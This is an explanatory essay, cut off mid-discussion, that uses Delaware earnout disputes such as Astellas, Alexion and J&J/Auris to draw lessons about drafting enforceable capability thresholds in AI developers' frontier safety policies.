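# What earnout disputes teach about drafting enforceable AI capability thresholds

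## How an earnout works and what it shares with an AI capability threshold

An earnout is the part of a company's price that the buyer pays only if an agreed milestone is met after the sale. The milestone may be a financial result, such as sales over two years, or an event, such as a regulator's approval of a drug. Developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to set similar conditions for themselves in published frontier safety policies, which state the safeguards a model will need if it reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. Milestones and thresholds are both triggers, which are stated conditions that bring an obligation into force when they are met. Courts have spent years deciding whether milestones were met and whether buyers deliberately avoided meeting them, while the first frontier safety policy dates from 2023.

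### Why buyers and sellers agree to an earnout

Buyers and sellers usually agree to an earnout because they cannot agree on a price. *Earnouts in M&A* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, cites a survey of investors in which 92 percent rated bridging a valuation gap as an important or very important motive, and 81.6 percent rated protection from overpaying the same way. Pricing theory assumes that buyer and seller expect the same future for the business, and Gilson's *Value Creation by Business Lawyers* (1984) treated the earnout as the deal lawyer's solution when they don't.

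Suppose a company has a steady existing business and one medical device awaiting approval. The seller says the company is worth $120 million and the buyer says $80 million. The device accounts for the whole difference, because it would add $40 million if the regulator approved it. The seller thinks approval is 90 percent likely and the buyer thinks it is 30 percent likely. They settle on $80 million now and $40 million more if approval comes within three years. The seller values that promise at 0.9 × 40, or $36 million, so it believes it has sold for $116 million. The buyer values it at 0.3 × 40, or $12 million, so it believes it has paid $92 million.

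No flat price could have done this. The opening figures of 120 and 80 treat approval as certain and as hopeless, but even by their real odds the seller would refuse anything below $116 million and the buyer anything above $92 million. The earnout covers the $24 million between them, which is the $40 million payment multiplied by the 60-point gap in their odds. It also spares the buyer from paying $120 million for a company whose device never reaches the market. (The sum ignores interest and the seller's dislike of risk, both of which would shave something off the $36 million.)

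Earnouts are most common where such gaps are widest. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) found them in 78 percent of 2025 deals for biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, against 24 percent of private-company deals outside the life sciences. The second figure is up from 17 percent in 2014–2022, but Business Law Today's *Announcing the ABA’s 2025 Private Target Mergers & Acquisitions Deal Points Study* reports a fall from 26 to 18 percent between the 2023 and 2025 editions of the American Bar Association's study. The samples and periods differ, so the trend is unclear. In the private-company deals with earnouts that CRA examined, the contingent payment made up roughly a quarter of the total value. The share was largest in small deals, where buyers typically know least about what they are buying, with a median of 39.2 percent in 2025 for deals under $10 million.

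### How the disagreement comes back

The buyer and seller still have different forecasts after they sign the contract. The law firm Freshfields says in *M&A Earnout Provisions* (2023) that disputes over earnouts often mean the parties have only postponed their argument about price. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, a Delaware judge, made the best-known version of this point in a case about children's soap.

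In 2007 Airborne, a company that sold a vitamin mixture as a cold remedy, bought the maker of a soap dispenser that marks a child's hand with ink that takes twenty seconds to wash off. Airborne paid $1 million at closing and promised an earnout of up to $26.5 million more if the product hit certain targets. Nine months later Airborne settled a false-advertising suit for $23.5 million, and the soap, by then on sale under the Airborne name, failed. The seller blamed Airborne. Laster (2009), in *Airborne Health, Inc. v. Squid Soap, LP*, ruled for Airborne on nearly everything and observed that an earnout "often converts today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation over the outcome". Laster reasoned that people can argue about the causes of a poor result as easily as about value.

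The device example shows how this happens even between honest people. Suppose both sides also accept, at signing, a one-in-five chance that the buyer will underfund the project, a risk the first calculation left out, and that an underfunded project always fails. The odds of 90 and 30 percent then apply only if the buyer funds the project properly. Three years pass without approval. By the seller's odds, the chance that the buyer underfunded the project is now 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71 percent. A bystander who shared the buyer's odds would get 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 26 percent. The same difference in beliefs that made the earnout attractive now leads the seller to blame the failure on the buyer's probable bad faith, while the bystander thinks the project was unlikely to succeed and probably failed despite proper funding.

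*Drafting Earnouts & Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* (Ervine, 2025) notes that disputes are more likely when the earnout is a larger part of the price and runs for longer. CRA distinguishes disputes over conduct from disputes over the number itself. In disputes over conduct, a court has to separate the effects of the buyer's decisions from those of the market and the regulator. In disputes over the number, the buyer may, for instance, have lowered reported profits by moving next year's marketing costs into the earnout period, while selling just as many units. If the seller stays in charge, the temptation to influence the result shifts to the seller. In an example from *Information Challenges and the Use of Earnouts in Mergers and Acquisitions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), a seller who has received $10 million and can earn up to $5 million more based on an accounting target will pursue the target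 at the expense of the company's long-term value.

### The Delaware rules

Most of the leading cases come from Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies. *Delaware Dominant in Choice of Law for Merger Agreements* (2010) quotes a study finding that about 66 percent of merger agreements between public companies in 2004–2008 chose Delaware law. Companies from other states choose it too, which the lawyer Piotr Korzynski, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *From “Dexit” to “Dentry”*, attributes to judges who know such disputes, decide them quickly and hold the parties to their terms. The law professor David Hoffman and three co-authors collected 13,962 merger agreements and found that only about 8.6 percent sent disputes to arbitration, a private procedure in which the decision-maker can settle both facts and law. In *A Love Letter to M&A Practice in Delaware's Court of Chancery*, Hoffman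 describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which expert judges attract disputes, and the resulting precedents make later judgments better informed.

Delaware judges read a contract as a reasonable outsider would, whatever either side privately meant. Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Rejects Earn Out Claim* (2017) describes a sale in which the energy company Exelon promised Deere extra payments if three wind farm projects reached certain milestones. Local ordinances made one of them impossible. The court rejected the claim that another wind farm, a hundred miles away and not mentioned in the agreements, could stand in for it. Judges read promises about behaviour just as literally. *Lazard v. Qinetiq* (Healy and Cogen, 2015) describes a buyer that promised to take no action "intended" to reduce the earnout, then did things it probably knew would reduce the chance of payment. The Delaware Supreme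 Court held that knowing is different from intending, and the seller lost.

Buyers often make a more active promise to use commercially reasonable efforts to reach the milestones. The phrase has no settled meaning, so much depends on how the parties define it. When Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought the surgical robot maker Auris in 2019, for $3.4 billion upfront and up to $2.35 billion more on ten milestones, it agreed to treat Auris's robots as it usually treated its own "priority medical device products". Lawyers call this an inward-facing standard because it compares the buyer's efforts with its own practice. An outward-facing standard uses other companies for comparison; in a case Freshfields describes, it was a company with substantially the same resources and expertise. Inward-facing clauses tend to favour the buyer, but as Justice Abigail LeGrow pointed out for the Delaware Supreme Court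 in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), they can favour the seller when the buyer leads its industry and has promised the treatment it gives its best products.

Delaware law reads an implied covenant of good faith into every contract. One of its two uses is to fill a gap when something happens that the parties could not have anticipated, and judges are strict about this use. J&J's regulatory milestones all specified approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through 510(k) clearance, for which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After the sale, the FDA closed that route for the first version of Auris's main robot. The trial court used the covenant to substitute a different route. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment, reasoning that two sophisticated companies could have foreseen the change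 and written a fallback. It left in place the finding that J&J had broken its efforts promise on the later milestones.

The covenant also governs how a party uses its discretion. LeGrow cites an older Delaware decision under which a party with discretion to decide whether a condition has occurred must do so in good faith. An AI developer that judges its own models against its own threshold has much the same discretion.

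### What a safety policy promises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers have built on these policies in California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

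Nobody can say in advance when a model will be able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, so a developer promises certain protections once a model has that ability, rather than by a set date. Anthropic's protections have included filters on the model's inputs and outputs, limits on who may use it, and security against theft. The first version of its policy also committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the protections were ready. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that commitment.

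A capability threshold is attractive for much the same reason as an earnout. A researcher who gives a dangerous capability a 5 percent chance of arriving within three years and a colleague who gives it 80 percent will never agree on how much to spend on safeguards today. They can agree on what to do if it arrives, because the sceptic thinks the promise will probably cost nothing. But they can expect to disagree again when a test result is ambiguous.

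### The six parts of a trigger

Any trigger in a contract or policy has six parts, which its drafters either specify or leave to chance. The event is what has to happen, the measurement is how people find out whether it has, and the decision-maker is whoever decides whether it has. The consequence is what must follow. A duty of conduct governs how the party in control behaves in the meantime, and a rule for change covers what happens if circumstances or the document change. The table applies these six parts both to J&J's first milestone for iPlatform, Auris's operating-room robot, and to the threshold for automated AI research in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, using details from LeGrow and Williams and Freund.

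| Part | J&J's first iPlatform milestone | Anthropic's AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 510(k) clearance for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure by the end of 2021 | A model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Measurement | The FDA's review of J&J's application | The company's own assessment |
| Decision-maker | The FDA, and a court if the parties disagree about the contract | Anthropic; an outside party checks its main procedural commitments once a year |
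| Consequence | $400 million to Auris's former stockholders | Pursuit of the relevant goals in the company's own safety roadmap |
| Duty of conduct | Commercially reasonable efforts to reach the milestone; no action meant to avoid payment | A Risk Report every three to six months; an officer to oversee compliance |
| Rule for change | Both sides must consent; no fallback if the FDA closed the 510(k) route | The company revises the policy itself |

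The parts of an earnout correspond fairly well to those of a capability threshold, though the duty of conduct fits awkwardly. J&J had promised to strive towards its milestone, but nobody wants a developer to strive towards a dangerous capability, so the developer's duty has to be to look for it. That makes elicitation central. Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model to show its full ability in a test. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation can miss a threshold, much as a buyer can miss a milestone by giving the project too few resources.

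The motive to avoid the trigger is similar as well. J&J ran the robot programme and would have owed $400 million had the first milestone been met in time. A developer runs the tests and bears the cost of the safeguards. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem. Williams and Freund report that one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in 2026 was that thresholds with very costly consequences had given the company an incentive not to declare that they had been reached.

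Lawyers disagree about which of the six parts does most to prevent litigation. Some would define the event so tightly that nobody can dispute whether it happened. Others care more about a fixed method of measurement and a named person to apply it, since the parties can agree that the event is clear and still dispute the figures. A third group favours broad duties of conduct because no drafter can list every manoeuvre in advance. Pessimists think that whoever controls the business and pays for the result will find a way around any wording.

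## The case for defining the triggering event precisely

Lawyers who favor defining the triggering event precisely start from how Delaware judges read contracts. If the words of a trigger have only one reasonable meaning, the judge applies it and ignores industry usage and what the negotiators told each other. This is a question of law, which a judge can often decide from written arguments alone. If the words have two reasonable meanings, the parties' intention becomes a question of fact, which they have to prove with old drafts, emails and witnesses. In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Zurn, 2024), a Delaware judge had to decide what counted as a successful trial of an antibody drug. The hearing, which also covered other claims, lasted seven days, and the record included more than 3,400 exhibits.

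Exact wording also makes a promise easier to price. In the earlier example, the seller of the medical device could put the chance of approval at 90 percent and the buyer could put it at 30 percent because they meant the same thing by approval. If the seller had meant approval for any use and the buyer had meant approval for one particular use, they would have been estimating the chances of two different events, and neither would have known what the $40 million promise was worth.

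A good definition also leaves less for the paying party to decide. Drug development shows why borrowing a field's own labels doesn't achieve this. Federal regulations divide human trials into three phases, which broadly test whether a drug is safe, whether it works in patients with the condition, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks in larger groups. But companies also speak of Phase 1b and Phase 2a, and some run "Phase 1B/2A" studies that combine features of both. After a sale, the buyer runs the trials and chooses what to call them. If a payment depended on the label "Phase 2", the buyer could delay the payment by calling the trial something else.

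The obvious solution is to define the triggering event by what the trial does. Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated to Pay $115 Million* calls a recent case about such a definition a "cautionary tale" on the importance of precision. That description fits, although the contract already had a precise definition and the sellers lost because of it.

### Astellas and "the disease or condition"

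Potenza, a developer of cancer therapies, and Astellas, a Japanese drug company, began working together in April 2015. Potenza did the early research, Astellas led the human trials, and Astellas had an option to buy the company. It used the option in December 2018, paying $164.4 million upfront. McCarter & English's *Astellas Pharma Inc Motion for Summary Judgment Granted in Part*, by the law firm that represented Astellas, puts the possible milestone payments at a further $240 million. Two of them led to a lawsuit. Astellas would owe $80 million on the initiation of the first Phase II trial of any product from the collaboration, and $35 million on the first Phase II trial of a different product. (The contract used Roman numerals, which helps to keep its Phase II apart from the regulator's Phase 2.)

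The drafters had been careful. They defined initiation as the first dose given to the first participant. Each payment could fall due only once, and Astellas had sixty days to make it. If a product skipped a phase, the skipped milestone counted as achieved. Whatever its label, a trial counted as Phase II if it was a human study "designed to evaluate a Development Product's short-term safety and preliminary efficacy", in patients with "the disease or condition", and the definition referred readers to the federal regulation on Phase 2 for more detail.

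Astellas tested three products in trials that it labelled Phase 1b. The trial plans allowed for expansion cohorts, which are extra groups of patients who join after earlier patients have tested the doses. The cohorts at issue used a statistical method called Bayesian Optimal Phase 2 design, or BOP2. Researchers state in advance how well the drug should work, then use the method to decide whether to continue or stop. Astellas eventually ended all three programmes without paying either milestone.

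Shareholder Representative Services (SRS), which represented Potenza's former stockholders, argued that the studies became Phase II trials once they began to test efficacy by a Phase 2 method. Both sides agreed that the trials had evaluated short-term safety and preliminary efficacy, which make up most of the definition. Astellas replied that a Phase 1b trial can also evaluate preliminary efficacy, and that "the disease or condition" means one disease. Its trial of ASP8374 was open to people with advanced solid tumours, "including but not limited to" seven named cancers, and the other two trials were similarly broad.

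In *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Astellas Pharma Inc*, Rennie (2026) ruled for Astellas on this point in March 2026 without a trial. Rennie read the word "the" in the contract's definition as referring to a single disease, so a study of several diseases could not be a Phase II trial under the contract, and no Phase II trial had ever begun. The ruling did not depend on the study's statistical design. SRS had offered expert testimony and evidence of industry practice, but Rennie saw no ambiguity for them to resolve. Rennie added that industry practice would have been of limited value even if the contract were ambiguous, because SRS, in arguing that Astellas's label did not control, had itself stressed that the parties wrote their own definition.

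The ruling is less inevitable than it sounds. Another clause provided that singular words include the plural unless the contract specified otherwise. Rennie held that a negotiated definition does specify otherwise, but on that view the clause could hardly ever apply to defined terms, where a missing plural matters most. The federal regulation refers to "a particular indication or indications" (an indication is a condition that a drug is meant to treat). Astellas took this to mean several indications within one disease, which is a possible reading but not the only one. Rennie's opinion also quotes the definition in two forms, first as "the disease or condition" and then, in the decisive passage, as "the disease or condition under study". Because the case depends on the word "the", the opinion should establish which version the parties signed.

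It's harder to say whether the result conflicts with scientific usage. Zurn's introduction to drug development, written for the antibody case, says that work from Phase 2 onwards must focus on a specific indication, which fits Rennie's reading. But cancer researchers also run Phase 2 trials across several tumour types at once, usually called basket trials. On Rennie's reading, a basket trial would not have triggered either payment, even if everyone in the field called it Phase 2.

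### How a buyer could design around the definition

SRS also sued about ten months too late. It had three years to sue for an unpaid milestone and filed on 20 September 2023. Even on its own theory, dosing in the first BOP2 cohort began in March 2019 and a second product followed that September, so Astellas would have been in breach on both payments by November 2019.

To get around this, SRS relied on Astellas's statements in January 2020 that none of the milestones had been met and that the work still under way was a "global Phase 1 study". A court can pause the limitations period if the claimant proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it had no means of learning the facts, relied on the other side's conduct and was harmed as a result. Rennie doubted that SRS had no means of learning the facts. Potenza had known during the collaboration that BOP2 cohorts were a possibility, and Astellas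 had disclosed by 17 January 2020 that it was expanding the trials. SRS never asked whether "Phase 1" meant the regulator's Phase 1 or the contract's. Rennie nonetheless left the question for trial because the two statements together might have misled a reasonable recipient.

Private definitions have a drawback that their supporters rarely mention. Once a contract gives a common term its own meaning, every progress report that uses the term becomes ambiguous. An AI developer that announced a model was "below the threshold" would cause the same confusion unless it explained which definition and test it had used.

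One claim survived, subject to the same timing problem. Astellas had promised to use commercially reasonable efforts to reach the milestones. The contract also had an anti-avoidance clause, which barred bad-faith actions whose primary effect was to prevent a milestone. Rennie thought SRS could plausibly show that the trials were designed to avoid the Phase II milestones if a product did not go on to Phase III.

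That last qualification shows how such a plan would work. Suppose a buyer tests a drug's efficacy in several cancers at once, inside a trial labelled Phase 1b. If the drug does well and moves straight to Phase III, the skipped-phase clause makes the Phase II payment due anyway. If the drug does badly, the buyer stops and owes nothing, even though it has learned much of what a Phase II trial would have shown. The sellers would therefore be paid only if the drug passed the efficacy test, although they had bargained for payment when the test began.

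Bloomberg Law's *Astellas Headed to Trial in Deal Case Worth Up to $115 Million* (2026) described the sellers' case as narrowed to a single theory, and Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* (2026) listed the trial for 22 June 2026, with Rennie presiding. So because the definition was exact, the parties did not need a trial about what Phase II meant, but they still faced one about what Astellas had intended and what it had led SRS to believe.

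A buyer who knows that including a second tumour type takes a trial outside the definition can avoid the trigger by enrolling patients with one. Vaguer wording gives the buyer some reason to stay clear of the boundary, because it can't be sure where the boundary is. AI developers design their own tests, as Astellas designed its own trials, so they could avoid an exact capability threshold in the same way. The skipped-phase clause is the part of the Astellas contract most worth copying. An equivalent clause in a safety policy would treat a threshold as reached if the developer released a model without running the test for it.

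### Alexion and the five criteria for success

Alexion bought Syntimmune in November 2018 for $400 million upfront and up to $800 million more tied to eight milestones. Syntimmune was developing an antibody drug, later called ALXN1830, for people whose IgG antibodies attack healthy cells. The drug lowers IgG levels. The first milestone was worth $130 million, and the usual way to reach it was to successfully complete a Phase 1 trial of a version injected under the skin.

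Alexion had at one point preferred a simpler trigger, the submission to the FDA of a plan for a later-stage trial. Syntimmune's negotiators agreed among themselves that this would be "easier and more objective". They turned it down because Alexion would decide whether to submit a plan, and might not do so even after a successful Phase 1 trial. They were right to worry, since an event can be perfectly clear and still lie entirely in the hands of the party that has to pay for it. (The final contract kept a submission of this kind as an alternative way to reach the milestone.)

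So the two sides negotiated a definition of success over many drafts. A Syntimmune employee described one draft as the work of "a lawyer trying to define something that he does not understand". The final definition had five criteria.

| Criterion for a successful Phase 1 trial | What happened in court |
|---|---|
| 1. The drug's levels and effects support dosing once a week or less often in long-term studies | Disputed; Zurn found the wording ambiguous and the criterion met |
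| 2. A concentration of 150 mg/ml that stays stable for nine months | Alexion conceded it |
| 3. An average IgG reduction of 50 percent, with no meaningful change in three other blood proteins | Alexion conceded it |
| 4. Safety results that permit continued dosing in further studies | Alexion conceded it |
| 5. The body's antibodies against the drug have no meaningful impact on its levels or effects, "as evidenced by total IgG reduction" | Disputed; Zurn found the wording clear and the criterion met |

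The second and third criteria had target figures and caused no dispute, which supporters of precision can fairly count in their favour. But the fourth criterion had no figure and caused no dispute either, so target figures can't be the only reason these criteria went undisputed.

The argument over the first criterion came from a trial called HV-108. One group of healthy volunteers received weekly doses for twelve weeks, and their IgG stayed down throughout. The drug also built up in their bodies, and Alexion did not know why. SRS, which represented the former owners in this case as well, said the criterion was about whether one dose a week would be frequent enough if Alexion ran a long study. Alexion said the data also had to justify starting a long study, which they could not do until someone had explained the build-up.

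Zurn thought both readings reasonable. The rest of the agreement, including its nested definitions, did not settle which was right, so Zurn turned to the negotiations. Emails showed that Alexion's lead negotiator, Aradhana Sarin, had asked colleagues to add a requirement that the drug be ready for Phase 2 or Phase 3. She would have had little reason to ask if the first criterion already covered it. Syntimmune had rejected several attempts to put readiness into the contract. The criterion was therefore about dosing frequency, and nothing in the data suggested that patients would need more than one dose a week.

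Zurn, by contrast, decided the fifth criterion on the text alone. Scientists track how a drug moves through the body by measuring its concentration in the blood, but the contract used IgG reduction as the evidence for both this movement and the drug's effect. Alexion argued that this could not be right and that the court should look at other signs, including the build-up. Zurn agreed that the record did not explain how IgG could directly measure the drug's movement, but held the parties to the measure they had chosen. An earlier draft from Alexion had said "including total IgG reduction", which would have allowed other evidence. The final version said "as evidenced by" instead, a change that helped cost Alexion $130 million.

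A literal reading hurt the sellers in one case and the buyer in the other. In both, the losing side asked the court to consider scientific practice, and the judge declined because the words were clear.

Alexion also tried to make its evidence fit the wording of the fifth criterion. Its August 2022 study report found that antibodies against the drug had "no impact" on drug concentrations or IgG levels, which was almost the criterion's language. In May 2023, less than two months before the trial, Alexion issued a new version. The only change Zurn knew of was from "impact" to "reduction". A rise in concentration would be an impact but not a reduction, so the new wording left room for Alexion's argument about the build-up, but Zurn gave it no weight.

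### What the other seven milestones were worth

The remaining milestones were mostly simpler. Two depended on the first dose in a pivotal trial (the kind that can support an application for approval), two on FDA approval, two on European approval, and one on a billion dollars of sales in a year. The parties agreed that none of these had happened, but they went to court because they disagreed about why.

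AstraZeneca acquired Alexion in July 2021 after promising its shareholders $500 million in recurring savings from the deal. Alexion reviewed all its programmes and ended ALXN1830 that December, citing the HV-108 data. An outside consultant had found enough evidence to resume the trial. Alexion had promised commercially reasonable efforts, measured against those of similar companies. Zurn held that Alexion broke that promise by ending the programme, a decision influenced by the pursuit of AstraZeneca's savings.

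That left the question of what the sellers had lost, since nobody could know whether the drug would have succeeded. Alexion said SRS had to prove that each milestone was more likely than not. Zurn (2025), in a second opinion under the same title, disagreed. What the sellers had lost was a set of chances, and a chance of less than half still has a value. For each milestone, Zurn multiplied the payment by its probability and discounted the result to the date of the breach:

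value = payment × probability ÷ (1 + *r*)^*n*

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate and *n* is the number of years until the payment would have fallen due. The probabilities came from internal estimates Alexion made shortly before the HV-108 results arrived. By then it was pursuing two conditions. For thyroid eye disease, it estimated a 43 percent chance of reaching a pivotal trial and a 30 percent chance of approval. For a form of transplant rejection, it estimated 50 and 34 percent.

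Zurn treated the two programmes as independent, so the chance that both would reach a pivotal trial was 0.43 × 0.50, or 21.5 percent, and the chance that at least one would was 0.43 + 0.50 − 0.215, or 71.5 percent. For approval, the same steps give 10.2 percent for both and 53.8 percent for at least one. SRS's expert had called the extra approvals needed in Europe "likely" without giving a figure, and Zurn converted that to 50.1 percent. Zurn treated the sales milestone the same way, assuming that both conditions first won approval.

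| Milestone | Payment ($m) | Probability | Expected payment ($m) | Value at breach ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal trial, first condition | 120 | 71.5% | 85.8 | 75.5 |
| Pivotal trial, second condition | 120 | 21.5% | 25.8 | 22.6 |
| FDA approval, first condition | 150 | 53.8% | 80.7 | 64.1 |
| FDA approval, second condition | 150 | 10.2% | 15.3 | 11.7 |
| European approvals, first condition | 25 | 29.5% | 7.4 | 5.5 |
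| European approvals, second condition | 25 | 2.6% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| $1 billion in yearly sales | 80 | 5.1% | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 670 | | 219.7 | 180.9 |

Zurn discounted the sales milestone at 9 percent and everything else at 3.58 percent, a corporate bond yield. Investors can spread the risk that one drug fails across many drugs, so they demand no extra return for bearing it. The sales milestone got a higher rate because sales rise and fall with the wider market.

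This is the calculation that the seller of the medical device did at signing, when it valued a 90 percent chance of $40 million at $36 million. Zurn did it after the breach, using the odds estimated by the buyer, Alexion. After the HV-108 results, Alexion had cut its estimate of the chance of approval to 10 percent for each condition, which would have reduced the expected value of the two FDA milestones from $96 million to $30 million. Zurn preferred the earlier estimates because Alexion had made them before anyone wanted to end the programme.

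SRS had asked for the full amount of all seven payments, about $755 million with interest, arguing that a party that wrongly prevents a condition from being met cannot rely on its failure. Zurn refused. The probability-weighted award came to about $220 million with interest, and anything more would have been a windfall.

The sellers therefore received the whole $130 million for the milestone they could prove had happened, and about 27 cents on the dollar, before interest, for those that Alexion's breach had made unattainable. Once a well-defined event occurs, nobody has to estimate anything, but this helps only if the party in control lets the event happen.

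### When looser words work, and who is there to check them

Two further rulings in 2026 dealt with a much looser promise in the same contract. Syntimmune had guaranteed that its drug materials complied "in all material respects" with the "applicable" manufacturing requirements, without listing them. The two sides' experts disagreed about what the requirements were and whether the materials met them, and the court had to appoint its own expert. Zurn (2026), in a letter ruling of 27 May under the same title, found that Syntimmune had broken the promise and awarded Alexion about $11 million, which rose to just under $12 million in July.

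The word "applicable" caused much of the trouble. "In all material respects" is just as vague, but it caused less trouble because Delaware judges have interpreted it many times and agree that it excludes trivial faults. Repeated interpretation by courts can make a broad phrase predictable, but AI safety policies have no such body of decisions, which strengthens the case for defining their terms precisely.

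On 3 August, in another letter with the same title, Zurn (2026) settled how to calculate interest on the $130 million, which had been due since October 2022. The sellers would receive interest on the whole sum until September 2024. After that, they would receive interest only on what was left after Alexion subtracted any part of its own award that the money in escrow did not cover. The parties were still working out the final order nearly eight years after the sale.

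Supporters of precision can answer most of this by saying that the drafters weren't precise enough. "One or more diseases" would have closed the gap in the Astellas contract, and a separate sentence about readiness for later trials would have settled the first criterion in Alexion's. Both fixes are easy to see in hindsight, but the Astellas drafters had defined Phase II and initiation and written rules for skipped phases and plurals, and they still missed the case that arose. Drafting a capability threshold is also harder than drafting a contract for the sale of a drug company, because federal regulations give the buyer and seller a fairly stable account of what the phases of a trial are for.

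The drafters of an earnout also have an opponent. Syntimmune's negotiators read every draft for ways Alexion might avoid paying, and removed several. When the remaining wording proved ambiguous, Zurn used the record of what each side had proposed and refused to determine which meaning they had settled on. A developer that writes its own safety policy has no counterparty to strike out a convenient phrase, and if that phrase later turns out to have two meanings, there will be no rejected drafts from the other side to show which one was agreed.

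## The case for a fixed measurement method and a named decision-maker

However carefully the parties define an event, someone has to find out whether it happened. In the antibody case, a Delaware judge had to work out from clinical trial data how often patients would need a dose. Lawyers who put measurement first would rather settle the method, and who will apply it, at signing. Neither side knows at that point which method will favour it, so both have a reason to choose a sensible one. An independent accountant is also usually cheaper than a trial, and already knows how to treat revenue that a company has billed but not yet earned. If the accountant's answer binds both sides, they should have nothing left to take to court.

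Buyers and sellers often go to court over what an accountant can decide under their sale contract. Delaware judges issued at least five opinions on this question between February and August 2026.

### The usual procedure

The method begins with an accounting schedule, a contract attachment that sets out how to calculate the figure. When Stillfront bought the online game company Kixeye in June 2019, it agreed to pay $90 million, and up to $30 million more if Kixeye's adjusted EBITDA for the year exceeded $15 million. EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, is a common measure of operating profit. According to Traynor (2026), the calculation in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB* had to follow a schedule that included average monthly amounts for Kixeye's operating expenses.

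The steps after that are standard, and Laster (2026) lists them in *Georgia Security Solutions, LLC v. NewCBN, LLC*. The buyer calculates first, because it now holds the books, and sends the seller a statement. The seller has a fixed period to examine the records and object. If the seller doesn't object, the buyer's figure becomes final. If it does, it has to list the points it disputes, and the two sides negotiate. Whatever they can't agree on goes to an independent accountant, who reads written arguments from both sides and makes a binding decision.

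The deadlines vary by contract. The table compares Kixeye's with those in the sale of ControlByNet (the video monitoring business in Laster's case) and the sale of two industrial cleaning companies whose former owners sued in Ambro (2023), *Kevin Sapp v. Industrial Action Services LLC*.

| Step | Kixeye | ControlByNet | Industrial cleaning companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's statement | 45 days from the auditors' report | 60 days from the end of the earnout period | 90 days from the end of each earnout year |
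| Seller's objection | 30 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Negotiation | 30 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Accountant's decision | 30 days | — | 30 days |

Some contracts also discourage extreme positions. The ControlByNet accountant could not choose a figure above the higher of the two sides' figures or below the lower one. Rules about who pays the accountant can have a similar effect. Kixeye's former owners had to pay the fee unless the accountant found that Stillfront owed more than it had calculated. An opinion published by the Delaware Courts quotes a different rule, under which the side whose figure was further from the accountant's pays. Suppose the buyer says it owes nothing, the seller says it is owed $6 million, and the accountant finds that the buyer owes $2 million. Under the Kixeye rule, the buyer pays the fee, however much the seller exaggerated. Under the other rule, the seller pays,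 because its figure was wrong by $4 million and the buyer's by only $2 million. The second rule therefore gives both sides a reason to submit a figure they can defend.

As written, the Kixeye procedure takes about five months from the auditors' report. The accountant alone took about sixteen months, from November 2022 to March 2024. The dispute over Kixeye's 2019 profits ended in the Delaware Supreme Court in February 2026.

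### Why lawyers prefer revenue to profit

Mondaq's *Earnout Burnout* advises sellers to tie an earnout to revenue, because earnings depend on a long list of deductions and the parties can dispute each one. Suppose a business has revenue of $50 million and EBITDA of $15.5 million, with an earnout due if EBITDA exceeds $15 million. After the sale, the buyer charges the business 2 percent of revenue for shared legal and computing services. This $1 million charge lowers EBITDA to $14.5 million, so the seller loses the earnout even though revenue hasn't changed. To decide whether the charge was fair, someone has to estimate what the services were worth and whether the business would have bought them anyway.

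An accounting schedule helps, but the parties can still disagree about whether the buyer followed it, as CRA points out. Stillfront reported an adjusted EBITDA of about $6.7 million, less than half the target. Fortis Advisors, which represented Kixeye's former owners, alleged that Stillfront had retroactively raised the expenses for the months before the sale well above the amounts in the schedule.

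Buyers and sellers seem to share the preference for revenue. In SRS Acquiom's 2025 figures for deals outside the life sciences, at least 62 percent of earnouts used revenue and no more than 23 percent used earnings. But those figures don't measure how often each choice leads to a dispute. The argument that revenue causes fewer disputes rests on lawyers' experience and the logic of the example above. It's reasonable, but nobody has shown how large the difference is.

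The 2026 cases give some reason for doubt. Three of the five opinions concerned earnouts based on revenue, and in all three the contract counted only *recurring* revenue, which a company can expect again next year, such as subscriptions, so someone has to judge which sales recur. In *Second Run, LLC v. 1WorldSync, Inc*, Miller (2026) dealt with a definition that referred to the "predictable and recurring revenue components of recurring revenue streams", which gives little help in making that judgment.

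A revenue target removes the argument about costs, but the parties can still argue about which sales count and when. In *Monica v. Delta Data Software, Inc* (Winston, 2026), a customer's contract counted towards the target only if the customer made its first payment by 31 March 2025. The sellers allege that Delta Data told the customer it would void the invoice and there was no need to pay.

### Experts and arbitrators

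When a dispute reaches the accountant, the accountant's powers and the procedure they must follow depend on whether the contract makes them an expert or an arbitrator. An expert answers a limited factual or technical question and leaves the law to a court. An arbitrator takes the place of a judge and can decide legal claims and award damages. In 1910 the US Supreme Court upheld a valuation of a waterworks for the city of Omaha, although the engineers who made it had examined the company's books with nobody from the city present. That would have been enough to void the result of an arbitration, but the court found that the engineers were there to use their own judgement and could inform themselves as they saw fit.

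In *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC*, Laster (2018) explained why the distinction still matters in Delaware. Informa had bought the media company Penton for $1.46 billion in cash and $100 million in shares. It also owed the seller part of any tax savings from the sale, a later payment much like an earnout. The seller received only the resulting refund when Informa applied a deduction to a tax period before the sale, but 40 percent of the benefit when Informa applied it to a later period. Informa applied $40 million of deductions to the earlier periods, which meant a payment of about $600,000. The seller would have received roughly $16 million if Informa had applied them to later periods.

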